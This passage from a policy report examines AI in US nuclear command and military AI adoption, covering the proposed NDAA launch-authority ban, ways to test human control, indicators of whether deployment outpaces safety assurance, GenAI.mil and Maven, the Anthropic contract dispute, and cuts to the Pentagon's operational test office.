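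As of early December 2026 the ban was not law. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* reports that a Senate vote to begin debate failed on 14 July, with 50 in favour and 46 against. The House passed a less detailed bill on 22 July. According to BillTrack50 (2026), the Senate withdrew the motion to take up its own version the next day. Staff began reconciling the two texts in September anyway. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still expected a defence act to pass, but predicted no floor action before December.

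Democrats blocked the bill over military action against Iran and the overall level of spending, so the delay isn't evidence that senators oppose the ban. But negotiators can still drop provisions. In early December, Yeni Şafak's *Hegseth urges Congress to approve $1.5 trillion defense budget* reported that 12 senators wanted to remove sections on cooperation with Israel. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* described support for a new autonomous warfare command as doubtful.

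If passed, the ban would change little in current practice, since American officials already reject AI in launch authority. It would mainly stop a later administration from reversing that policy without Congress. It would not cover a system that advises the President, and it leaves out a ban on using AI to target nuclear weapons, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The *SAM AI Bill* (2026), from Gillibrand's office, would classify any AI use related to NC3 as a "high-consequence" application, so it would at least cover the warning and planning tools that the launch ban misses.

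Other parts of the Senate text come closer to being testable. They would require ways for operators to intervene in or shut down a system, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, adequate monitoring data, and records of how a system selects targets. The committee also wants a central database of failures and near misses. But the main standard remains "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase that existing Pentagon policy uses without clearly defining it. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that the Senate text also does not directly address the Pentagon's power to waive its reviews of autonomous weapons.

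### When human control does lower the risk

Human control still has value. If warning channels stay separate and officers learn to doubt each one, the officers can catch errors that the AI's developers never thought of. Unlike a classifier trained only on sensor data, an officer can notice, for example, that an alarm makes no political sense, or that it shows five missiles when any real attack would probably involve hundreds.

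Separation has to be built into the equipment as well as the training. Kimball proposes that AI used in early warning should have no physical connection to launch authority. This would prevent a false alarm from directly triggering a launch, but it would not protect the officers' judgment. To protect their judgment, officers also need a feed that the AI has not filtered and enough practice to read it under pressure.

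AI could also help officers question a warning. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Similar tools could compare a suspected launch with the infrared signatures of earlier ones, or look for unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. These uses are promising because technical faults have caused several past false alarms. The safest design would keep the doubtful track on the officer's screen and show the reason for doubt beside it, because officers could not challenge the software's judgment if it had already deleted the track.

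### Making human control testable

Arms Control Today's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that agreements must turn the principle of human launch authority into operational safeguards. Several proposals from 2025 and 2026 try to do so:

- Shanahan wants explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also wants studies that trace how AI in conventional systems could influence nuclear decisions, with teams that deliberately try to make those systems fail.
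- Kimball would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets, including during a war, and build in barriers that block any step towards nuclear use without human approval. The regular reports on AI tools that his association wants would go to a standing group of government experts.
- Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes that Washington and Beijing agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they can't use the same words for different degrees of machine autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would require a human decision before any AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. The Straits Times reports that neither government has publicly endorsed these ideas.

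An inspector could easily check some of these safeguards, such as whether a report discloses its use of AI or whether a cable connects two systems. None of the proposals, as described, sets a standard for how well the person must perform.

One such standard would be a minimum decision time. A command could require that officers have at least ten minutes with the original sensor data after an AI system raises an alarm, and use exercises to check whether they get it. This might be possible with the 30 minutes of warning that Hays gives for some intercontinental attacks, but not with a submarine-launched missile that arrives within minutes, unless the President gave up the option of launching before the warheads land. Kimball recommends moving away from prompt retaliation in any case, and this would probably give leaders more time than any AI tool could. Supporters of launch on warning would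 object that an adversary who knows about a guaranteed delay also knows how quickly it needs to strike.

Another standard would be a measured override rate, but a single figure would not show whether officers reject the right outputs. Rejecting 10% of an AI system's outputs is excellent if those are exactly the wrong ones, but alarming if half of all outputs are wrong. Testers need to plant errors and report the rates at which officers accept wrong outputs and reject correct ones. The second rate is needed because an officer who distrusts everything would accept no wrong outputs but would be useless in a real attack.

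The same officers should also work through comparable exercises without the AI. If they catch more false warnings on their own, the AI is weakening the human check that was supposed to make up for its faults.

Nuclear forces could feasibly run these tests. A crew facing one planted error a week would need almost six years to reach 300, while ten crews would need about seven months. But pooling the crews' results gives only an average, which could hide a weak crew. Weekly errors would also keep officers more alert than they would be after years without a fault, so real performance might well be worse than the test results.

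The President, at the top of the chain, is much harder to test. No command can put a President through 300 drills, and a new President may take office with no experience of the system. A measured standard for human control could therefore apply only to the officers and equipment that determine what reaches the President.

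## What "outpacing" means and which indicators could show it

The claim that AI deployment is outpacing safety assurance can mean three different things:

- *Rate*: the number of AI systems in use is growing faster than the work of assuring them.
- *Shortfall*: systems in use lack the assurance that their use requires.
- *Sequence*: systems enter service before anyone has finished assuring them.

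The Lawyers Committee on Nuclear Policy makes a claim about rates when it compares how fast deployment and assurance are accelerating. Hays's complaint about satellite networks without nuclear certification is about sequence. A shortfall is the most serious of the three, because it means someone is relying on a system today without enough evidence that it is safe.

Each claim can be true while the other two are false, as these invented cases show:

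| Invented case | Rate | Shortfall | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A command triples its office chatbots but adds only half as many testers again. Each chatbot needs a quick check and gets it before release. | True | False | False |
| A warning aid passes a full test before it enters service. Officers later start using it for a task that nobody tested. | False | True | False |
| A maintenance predictor runs for three months alongside the usual inspections while testers finish evaluating it. | False | False | True |

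The maintenance predictor has no shortfall as long as the usual inspections continue, because its trial use then requires little assurance.

Whether there is a shortfall also depends on who decides how much assurance a use requires. In an AI strategy cleared for publication in April 2026, the Department of the Air Force wrote that testing should produce "sufficient evidence for a rapid fielding decision" rather than an exhaustive checklist. It also wants testing effort to match mission risk, which is reasonable. But a service that lowers its own requirement can reduce its official shortfall without making any system safer. An outside reviewer therefore needs a fixed standard, such as a tolerable failure rate for a stated use.

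### A backlog in numbers

A simple model with invented numbers shows how a gap could grow. Suppose the armed forces put 10 AI systems a month into service and assess six. The number of unassessed systems after *t* months is:

U(*t*) = (10 − 6) × *t* = 4*t*

After a year, 48 of the 120 systems are unassessed. The assessed share is 60% after one month and 60% after twelve, so an official could truthfully report steady coverage while the backlog grew every month. If testers assess systems in order of arrival, a system that enters service at the end of the year waits eight months for its assessment.

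Now suppose that testers double their output to 12 systems a month in the second year, while the forces still add 10. Assurance is then growing faster than deployment, so the claim about rates is false. But the backlog falls by only two systems a month and takes two years to clear. A department could therefore hire enough testers to make the claim about rates false and still have a large backlog.

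Frequent updates cause a different problem, which is that a model can be replaced before its evaluation is finished. Suppose a supplier replaces a model every 30 days, and evaluating each version takes 90 days from its release. Testers finish evaluating the first version 60 days after it has left service. The same is true of each later version, so no version is fully evaluated while it is in service.

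More testers would not solve this. Three teams working in parallel could evaluate every version and finish one evaluation a month, as fast as new versions arrive. The backlog would not grow, but each result would arrive after its version had been replaced. If a model stays in service for *R* days and its evaluation takes *E* days, the share of time during which users have a fully evaluated model is 1 − *E*/*R*, or zero if *E* is longer than *R*. With monthly replacement, a 20-day evaluation would give users a fully evaluated model for a third of the time. The forces could keep each version longer, or withhold it until testers have finished, but then they would be using older models.

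DoD's 30-day target limits the delay between a model's public release and its deployment. It does not mean that a new model arrives every 30 days, so the example is stricter than the policy. But Courtney reports that the three largest services all routinely need three to six months or more just to authorise software for their networks. Thorough testing for a use close to nuclear decisions could easily take as long.

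### Why a plain count is not enough

A count that treats all unassessed systems as equal would mostly measure office software, because there is much more of it. The count would be 48 whether the systems were 48 scheduling tools or 47 scheduling tools and a missile-warning filter.

One solution is to give each use a weight. For example, a use in warning, nuclear planning or nuclear communications could count as 100, one in conventional intelligence as 10, and one in office work as 1. If Command A had 48 unassessed office tools, it would score 48. If Command B had two unassessed warning tools and one unassessed conventional intelligence tool, it would score 210. B's score would be more than four times A's, even though A has 16 times as many unassessed tools.

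The weights should reflect how likely an error is to get past the remaining checks and how much harm it would then do. A model of warhead ageing might therefore deserve a higher weight than its distance from a launch decision suggests. The Federation of American Scientists memo on risk assessment supports the general idea by recommending stricter oversight wherever a failure could directly affect escalation or the credibility of deterrence. It proposes no numbers, and no data could determine them, so whoever chooses the weights can influence the result. Reviewers should also publish the plain count for each class and check whether their conclusion holds under other weights. In the example, B remains worse as long as a warning tool has more than 19 times the weight of an office tool.

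The weights must also apply to uses, not products. Courtney proposes a 72-hour automated check for the lowest-risk software, which includes chatbots and document summaries. That would be enough for a chatbot summarizing a travel policy, but not for the same chatbot when the nuclear planner uses it as described earlier.

### Seven indicators

These seven measures could help to test the claim. In the table, "use" means one AI system doing one job.

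| Indicator | Definition | Who holds the data | Would support the claim | Would undercut it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested share | Uses in service with a completed test by people outside the programme, as a share of all uses in service | Programme offices, the services' test organisations | Well below 100% for warning and planning tools, or falling | Close to 100% for those tools, in the version now in service |
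| Fielding time against testing time | Days from a model's release to its first operational use, against days from release to a finished test for that use | DoD's central AI office, suppliers, test organisations | Fielding usually comes first | Testing usually finishes first |
| Waivers | Test or safety requirements that officials set aside, per 100 uses in service | The officials who grant them | Rising, especially near nuclear decisions | Rare, brief and limited to minor requirements |
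| Retests after updates | Share of changes to a model, its instructions or its data that testers check before use | Suppliers, programme offices | Most changes reach users without a retest | Almost none do |
| Evaluators per system | Qualified testers for each use that needs testing | Personnel offices, test organisations | Falling, with no gain in what each tester can do | Steady or rising, or falling only because good tests now take less work |
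| Findings open at fielding | Serious known faults that nobody has fixed when a system enters service | Test organisations, officials who accept the risk | Common, or rising per system | Rare, each with a tested workaround |
| Reported near misses | AI errors that someone caught before they did harm, per 1,000 hours of use | Operating units | Rising while reporting habits stay the same | Falling while reporting habits stay the same |

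Civilian agencies already publish data of this kind. Each year they must list their AI uses in an inventory run by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). DoD is exempt, but the civilian inventory shows how such measures can mislead.

Even counting AI uses is difficult. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* reports that agencies listed about 3,600 uses for 2025. NASA's total rose from 18 to 425, which was more than a quarter of the government-wide increase, but a spokeswoman said there had been no major change in how much AI the agency used. NASA had started to list research uses that it had previously left out. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, reports that NASA's total had fallen in the previous inventory, also because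 of a change in the rules on research. NASA's figures are therefore a poor measure of the speed of deployment, because they mostly reflect changes in what was reported.

The *tested share* is the most direct measure of a shortfall, but it depends on complete records. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) requires agencies to state whether they tested each deployed "high-impact" use beforehand and whether anyone reviewed it independently. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85% of these uses lacked some of the required information about risk. The untested share may be smaller, because an agency can test a use well and still leave the field blank. Tests that agencies do report may also have been easy to pass.

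An agency can also raise its tested share by moving untested systems out of the group that needs testing. Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across two years and found 32 that agencies had downgraded from the riskier category. In more than half of these cases, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around an April 2026 compliance deadline, in some cases removing the high-impact label. These changes may have been honest corrections. But the same test would be dangerous for nuclear systems, because any tool with a human in the loop could be exempted on the grounds that the officer's judgment was officially the principal basis for the decision.

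*Fielding time* depends on when a trial becomes a deployment. OMB requires answers about testing only for fully deployed high-impact uses, so a tool can serve real users for months as a "pilot" without those answers. According to Brookings, pilots and uses still in development made up nearly 60% of the civilian entries with a known stage. To prevent gaming, fielding time should be measured from when anyone first relies on the tool's output for real work. Averages can also mislead, since a hundred office tools tested within a day could hide a warning tool that took a year.

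*Waivers* are an ambiguous indicator, whether there are many or few. Under OMB's rules, an agency's chief AI officer can waive a safety practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. Such a waiver at least shows that someone considered the risk. In late 2024, the Department of Defense's *Statement on DoD’s Compliance with M-24-10 and Transparency of AI Use* (2024) reported no waivers. But DoD was still building its list of AI uses, so the absence of waivers is weak evidence that those uses met the requirements.

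The number of waivers also falls when a requirement disappears. Courtney describes a monthly Barrier Removal Board at DoD that can waive any requirement not set by law, and the Air Force has told its own data and AI board to shift from managing risk to "aggressive barrier removal". If such a board abolished a test for everyone, no programme would need a waiver from it. National policy changed in a similar way in June 2026, when a presidential memorandum replaced one from the Biden administration. The old memorandum came with a framework that identified high-impact national security uses and set minimum safety practices. EPIC, a privacy group that opposes the change, argues in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* that the new memorandum has no such framework. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate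 Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, the new memorandum does order officials to write a new policy on AI in national security systems and to set up a dedicated test range. Waiver counts from before and after June 2026 will therefore be hard to compare.

*Retests after updates* would reveal the problem of frequent replacement, but DoD may not collect the data. Federal News Network's *Study finds major shortcomings in Air Force processes to test AI technologies* (2023) reports a National Academies finding that the Air Force built its test system around fixed milestones before a weapon enters service. AI needs testing for as long as it is in use. In 2026 Courtney still found that DoD's monthly AI reporting concentrated on new capabilities rather than older ones whose performance might be drifting. Programmes could game this indicator by calling most changes minor or repeating a short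 test the model already passes. Suppliers may also change a model without telling its users.

The number of *evaluators per system* matters because testing takes skilled people. In *The Pentagon’s Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2025), the two most recent directors of operational test and evaluation at the time, warned that many of DoD's most experienced testers were being pushed out just as software development sped up. But a falling ratio isn't always bad, since better tools can let one tester do the work of several, and Schmidt and Guertin want a test workforce with more automation. Which staff are counted also matters. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that DoD's Responsible AI Division had filled three of its 10 posts. That is a bad sign for oversight, but it doesn't measure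 a shortage of testers, because the office mainly provides guidance and training.

The indicator *findings open at fielding* can make careful programmes look worse. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on 10 military AI projects, six of whom said their teams had identified risks in operational use. Those six projects should not rank below the other four, whose teams may have looked less hard. The indicator should therefore count only open serious faults, and reviewers should read it alongside the amount of testing. Otherwise, a programme manager could improve the figure by testing less or by persuading someone to reclassify a serious fault as minor.

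*Near-miss* counts have the same weakness, because they rise when staff become more willing to report. Planting errors can partly correct for this. Suppose testers plant 50 errors in an exercise and crews report 20 of them, or 40%. If the crews also report eight real errors in ordinary work, the actual number there is probably around 20, provided real errors are about as easy to notice as planted ones and crews report them as readily.

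These indicators are most useful together, because artificially improving one often worsens another. For example, a command that relabels its deployments as pilots would appear to improve its fielding time, but its number of long-running pilots would rise.

### How much weight an observation deserves

Since outsiders will rarely see these figures for nuclear systems, they have to judge the claim from fragments. A fragment counts as evidence only if it is more likely under one answer than under the other. The rule comes from the same theorem as the false-alarm calculation earlier:

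odds after = odds before × P(observation if the claim is true) / P(observation if the claim is false)

No test report on an AI tool for nuclear warning is public, but this is only weak evidence that such tools lack adequate tests. If adequate tests don't exist, the probability of seeing no public report is perhaps 99%. If they do exist, they are almost certainly secret, so the probability might still be 95%. The first probability is about 1.04 times the second, so someone who thought it 50% likely that the tools lack adequate tests should raise that to only about 51%.

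A missing report would be much stronger evidence if the organisation published nine out of ten of its test reports. An adequate test would then go unpublished only 10% of the time, the ratio would be about 10, and the observer's confidence in the claim should rise from 50% to 91%. These percentages are invented, but their exact values do not affect the conclusion that secrecy makes missing reports nearly worthless as evidence for the claim.

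Official reassurance is also very weak evidence against outpacing, because a commander would probably promise rigorous testing whether or not the tests were adequate. Admissions that embarrass the speaker deserve more weight. Three of the 10 officials in GAO's survey said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. That answer is much more likely in a department with weak assurance than in one with strong assurance.

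But the survey covered military AI in general, and nuclear systems have stricter rules. It is good evidence about DoD's habits, though it is weaker evidence about a missile-warning tool than about conventional intelligence software, which appears to fall outside those rules.

KJZZ and Military Times covered the same October 2026 GAO report, so together they provide evidence from only one audit. The Federation of American Scientists' two expert meetings are also not fully independent of each other.

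### What nobody counts in public

The federal inventory of AI uses, the largest public record of American government AI, omits almost everything discussed here. Congress wrote the inventory requirement into law in 2022 but exempted DoD. OMB's guidance also exempts the intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system at other agencies. The Department of Energy, whose nuclear security agency maintains the warheads, listed 340 uses in 2025, according to FedScoop, but it did not have to include AI in its national security systems or most basic and applied research.

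Ending the exemption would not reveal everything. OMB lets agencies certify common uses collectively instead of describing each one, unless a use is high-impact. The list of common uses includes summarising long reports and running security controls on computer networks. In a nuclear command, those could be the planner's chatbot and the program that disconnects suspicious machines, two of the hard cases described earlier. If so, the inventory might not describe either one individually.

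DoD does keep internal records. In its 2024 statement, it said it was building an initial list of AI uses similar to those required of other agencies. The Department of the Air Force launched a registry called CLARA in August 2024. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force releases new tool to track development, spending on AI efforts* (2024), officials wanted it to track progress, spending and duplicated projects, partly because Congress had asked how much the service was spending on AI. They did not list tracking test results as a purpose. Unless the Air Force has since added test results, CLARA could help show how fast deployment is growing but not how much of it has adequate assurance.

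CLARA also appears to be incomplete. In November 2026, ExecutiveGov reported that Air Force Materiel Command, which develops and maintains the service's equipment, planned to spend about six months cataloguing its data and AI and logging every AI use in the registry. A large rise in CLARA's total over that period could therefore come mostly from late recording of existing uses, as NASA's did.

Some relevant tools would not appear in the Air Force's records. Air Combat Command's *Data and Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance* (2026), an instruction for one of the service's main commands, requires units to register their AI uses and models in official Air Force repositories. Models that support intelligence go to a separate repository under the Director of National Intelligence, because the details may be classified. The instruction also does not apply to the Space Force, which operates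 the missile-warning satellites. A reviewer tracing an AI-processed image from a satellite to a nuclear plan would need access to several registries with different owners.

### What auditors could safely publish

Publishing information about nuclear systems is dangerous mainly when it reveals details that would help an adversary, such as which sensor uses which model, what inputs confuse the model and where an alarm threshold lies. Auditors could withhold these details and still publish most of the indicators as aggregate figures for each class of use, including the share tested, the median delay between fielding and testing, and the number of serious findings still open.

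OMB's rules on waivers are a useful precedent. Even when an agency keeps a use secret, it must publish how many of its uses have a waiver and how many requirements it has waived for each. Agencies could also publish the number of "yes" answers to OMB's yes-or-no questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and fail-safes, since these totals would not identify any system.

Figures for small classes need more protection. If a class contains only two warning tools and the published tested share is 50%, an adversary can infer that one of them is untested. An adversary could also compare two annual reports to learn that a newly added tool is untested. Auditors could combine small classes, publish ranges such as "75% to 90%", or delay publication by a year. They could give the exact figures to Congress in a classified annex.

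Cleared reviewers could also check whether the records are accurate. GAO's survey covered 10 of more than 300 military AI projects and relied on what officials reported. Even if GAO had chosen the projects at random, three "don't know" answers out of 10 would be consistent with a true share from about 7% to 65%. A review of nuclear-adjacent systems should draw a larger random sample and examine the test evidence. If reviewers checked 60 uses and found an adequate test for every one, they could state with 95% confidence, using the 3/*n* rule, that no more than about 5% of all such uses lacked one, and they could publish that result without naming any system.

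A government might still refuse to publish bad results, arguing that an adversary could see them as a weakness to exploit. That concern is legitimate for a specific, unrepaired fault. But if officials can choose what to publish after seeing the results, they will tend to release the good ones, and the public should discount whatever appears. Congress could avoid this by setting the list of indicators and the publication date before the reviewers begin.

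## Deployment speed and testing capacity in the US military

Outsiders can't see the indicators for nuclear systems, but they can follow how fast DoD as a whole adopts AI and how many people oversee its testing. Both changed sharply between May 2025 and late 2026.

### The January 2026 memorandum

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), a name DoD has also used since September 2025. The memorandum orders the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. It requires the Chief Digital and AI Office to get the latest commercial models to users within 30 days of public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. The office must also report monthly on how quickly seven flagship projects deploy AI, and rank a longer list of projects by speed and impact.

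The memorandum also gives the Barrier Removal Board the power to waive requirements that are not in statute. It says that DoD must eliminate "blockers" in areas that include certification and test and evaluation. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that Hegseth counts testing itself among the obstacles. The wording is loose, however, and could also mean that DoD should remove whatever makes tests slow, which would be good for assurance.

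Officials must also accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The memorandum doesn't define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how well a model's behaviour matches what people want from it, but Hegseth may have meant agreement between offices. Either way, he makes no exception for uses where a mistake would be catastrophic. His judgement is reasonable for a tool that fills in travel forms, where delay wastes time and errors do little harm. It is much weaker for software that interprets missile tracks, because an error could mislead the President, while delay leaves the existing sensors and officers in place.

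The public text does not mention nuclear weapons or exempt any command from its orders. Hegseth addressed it to the commanders of all combatant commands, including STRATCOM. Each command had 30 days to choose at least three AI projects to speed up and to appoint someone to lead AI integration. STRATCOM's choices could be office tools or planning tools, and a classified annex covers further initiatives. The board's waiver power has no stated exception for nuclear surety rules, many of which are department policy rather than statute. There is no public sign that the board has waived any of these rules.

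The memorandum's metrics may matter more than its rhetoric. Besides speed, it requires measures of how much people use each AI system and how much it helps their mission, and says future funding will depend mainly on these. It requires no measure of how many uses have passed a test. A project leader who spends an extra month on testing will therefore fall in the monthly ranking, and none of the required metrics will credit the testing. Usage figures give some protection against bad software, because people abandon a tool that fails every day, but almost none against a fault that appears once in a million uses.

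### What DoD put into service in 2026

The most visible result is GenAI.mil, a website that gives DoD staff access to commercial chatbots. It opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and had more than a million users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026) puts the total at 1.5 million in June. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports more than 1.7 million users by the end of August, out of a workforce of over three million.

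In late September, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* that the platform had more users that week than its nine-month total as of August. Unless the two counts define a user differently, at least 300,000 people joined in under four weeks. They may have joined for ChatGPT and Grok, which DoD added on 31 August.

The chatbots on GenAI.mil are mostly far from nuclear decisions. ChatGPT and Grok are approved for "Impact Level 5", which covers sensitive but unclassified information, so classified nuclear plans should never reach them. DoD recommends them for paperwork, logistics and planning. Nextgov's *Pentagon adds Google's latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars* (2026) reports that by April users had built more than 100,000 AI agents on the platform, which are models set up to carry out particular tasks with some independence. Testing each agent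 for even one hour would take 50 people about a year.

Classified networks matter more to this question than unclassified ones. The January memorandum calls for leading models to be available "at all classification levels", and in May 2026 DoD signed agreements with eight companies to deploy AI on classified networks, according to ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot*. The agreements only permit deployment to begin, and public accounts don't give the number of classified users. ExecutiveGov adds that DoD is seeking AI tools that use several sources, including classified intelligence reports, to track space and missile threats. Those tools could end up close to missile warning systems.

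### How long a new model takes to arrive

In practice, DoD seems to have been much slower than its 30-day target. It announced its partnership with OpenAI in February 2026. In June, OpenAI expected ChatGPT to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*), but it arrived about eight weeks later than that. The launch came "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). OpenAI's newest model was not yet available on the service on launch day, and DefenseScoop reported that staff would get it "soon".

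Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro may have come closer to the target. Nextgov reports that it reached all GenAI.mil users in April after several weeks in preview. Whether it met the target depends on whether deployment is dated from the start or the end of the preview.

The main delay seems to be getting the "authority to operate", an official's formal permission to run software on a military network. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Chief Digital and AI Office, said in mid-2026 that this could take up to two years, so models might be out of date before anyone used them (ExecutiveGov). In September he said the whole path from a public call for proposals to the authority to operate "could be 18 months" (Defense One, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, 2026). He has cut the time for choosing a supplier from months to days and is trying out AI agents that do some of the compliance work.

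Long waits for an authority to operate are evidence against the simplest version of the outpacing claim, that the armed forces adopt new models without checks. But the authorization mainly concerns security. Reviewers check whether the software could leak data or let in an intruder, and they can approve a chatbot that is secure but often wrong. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested whether a model's answers are reliable enough for a given job.

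DoD could show how fast it fields models by publishing its own figures. *Air University's War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that Hegseth gave Stanley's office 30 days to define its speed metrics and required reports at least monthly after that. Those reports go to senior officials, not the public.

### Maven and the war in Iran

The Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir builds for DoD, is much closer to combat than GenAI.mil. It combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence on one map, marks possible targets, ranks the aircraft or missiles that could strike them, and lets an operator order the strike. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the think tank CSIS, estimates that it has about 80,000 users in 2026, extrapolating from 20,000 in May 2025 using Palantir's claim that use doubles every six months.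 Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reports that every combatant command has the system, so STRATCOM does too, but how STRATCOM uses it isn't public.

CSIS reports that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as they could have managed before. Many teams work at once and planners probably chose many of the targets beforehand, so the average of one target every 86 seconds is not the time people had to check each one. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army corps using Maven matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. The smaller staff leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake.

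All these figures measure speed or output. CSIS writes that Maven can speed up targeting decisions without loss of rigour, but it gives no error rate, and a system that finds ten times as many targets can also make ten times as many mistakes. The war showed that Maven works under operational pressure, which no laboratory test could show. It gave DoD a measured failure rate only if someone later checked what each strike hit.

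Maven's growth also affects the risk of common-cause failure. Stanley told a conference in September that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, and Defense One reports that DoD is extending it to logistics, force readiness and budgets. Analysts used to compare the output of several disconnected systems, which was slow and frustrating but made a shared fault less likely. If intelligence officers and nuclear planners now rely on the same platform, one labelling error could mislead both.

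Stanley thinks old methods are the greater danger and called them "the most risky course of action". He has a point about intelligence analysis. In 2022 a satellite company told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to look through a single day of its images, so without AI, often nobody looked at them at all. But the argument depends on what AI would replace. For missile warning, that is a certified system with trained crews, which an AI tool would have to outperform.

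### The dispute over "any lawful use"

The language model inside Maven was Anthropic's Claude. According to CSIS, Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on DoD's classified networks, and its terms barred their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The January memorandum required DoD to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by early July. Anthropic refused to accept that wording or drop its restrictions. DoD then designated the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months.

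Courts have disagreed about designating Anthropic a supply chain risk. A federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In September an appeals court upheld the main designation by two votes to one. That ruling still stood in mid-November, while Anthropic sought a rehearing.

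An assurance argument supports DoD's position. A commander needs to know that an AI tool will work when called on, just as the "always" half of the always/never rule requires nuclear weapons to work when ordered. A supplier that can change a model or forbid a use makes that less certain. The appeals court accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk.

The "any lawful use" standard is weak because it leaves out reliability. No law sets a maximum error rate for a summary of intelligence reports, so a use can be lawful but untested. A supplier's restrictions are also a crude check on function creep, and where they disappear, DoD's own rules are the only check left. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* describes a middle course, in which the models keep built-in safeguards but support all lawful uses. It is unclear what would happen if a safeguard blocked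 a lawful use. Neither of the restrictions that Anthropic defended concerned nuclear weapons, so the dispute is not evidence that DoD wants AI in nuclear command.

Replacing Claude also created a testing problem. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a Brazilian account of a BBC report from October 2026, says DoD had announced the end of its use of Anthropic's tools. The BBC's sources said analysts had still been using Claude through Maven the week before, including for operations related to Iran. The analysts used it to identify targets and write summaries that went up the chain of command. DoD had therefore relied for months on a model it had officially labelled a risk.

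Good results with Claude are even weaker evidence about another company's model than about Claude's next version. Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, admitted that the department had depended on a single supplier and could not easily start using others. He has promised never to rely on just one again. Having several models ready would make the next switch easier, but someone would have to test each model for each job.

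### Cuts to the operational test office

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) is DoD's main independent check on testing. Congress created it in 1983 after scandals over weapons that failed in the field. The armed services run most of the tests. DOT&E approves the test plans for major programmes, judges whether the tests were adequate and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress.

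In late May 2025, more than seven months before the AI memorandum, Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) gives the number of civilian posts before and after, as well as the number of programmes on the office's oversight list. Dividing one by the other gives a rough measure of workload:

| | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian posts | 89 | 30 | 45 |
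| Posts in space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Posts in cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 | 173 |
| Programmes per civilian post | 3.0 | 5.8 | 3.8 |

The workload per post almost doubled, then fell to about 30% above its original level. Most of the fall came from adding posts, but shortening the list also helped a great deal. If the list had stayed at 265 programmes, the 45 posts would have averaged 5.9 programmes each.

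The ratio is approximate. GAO counts programmes by fiscal year and posts by month, so the list may still have been longer than 173 when the number of posts was lowest. The posts also include managers and administrators who don't oversee programmes. Leaving out the front office and one unassigned post gives 3.7, 7.9 and 4.7 programmes per post, the same pattern.

Critics and officials quote several other starting points for the cuts, which makes them look larger or smaller:

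- Senator Warren's office (2026), in an August letter to Hegseth from members of the armed services committees, cites GAO for a fall from 126 authorised civilian posts to 30, or 76%.
- GAO's own table starts from 89, which makes the fall 66%. The other 37 posts may have been vacant, or DoD may have abolished them before May.
- A figure of 82 civilians also circulated in 2025 and gives a fall of 63%. It probably counts people actually at work.
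- Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* counts everyone, including uniformed staff, and has the office going from about 94 people to 46, or 51%.

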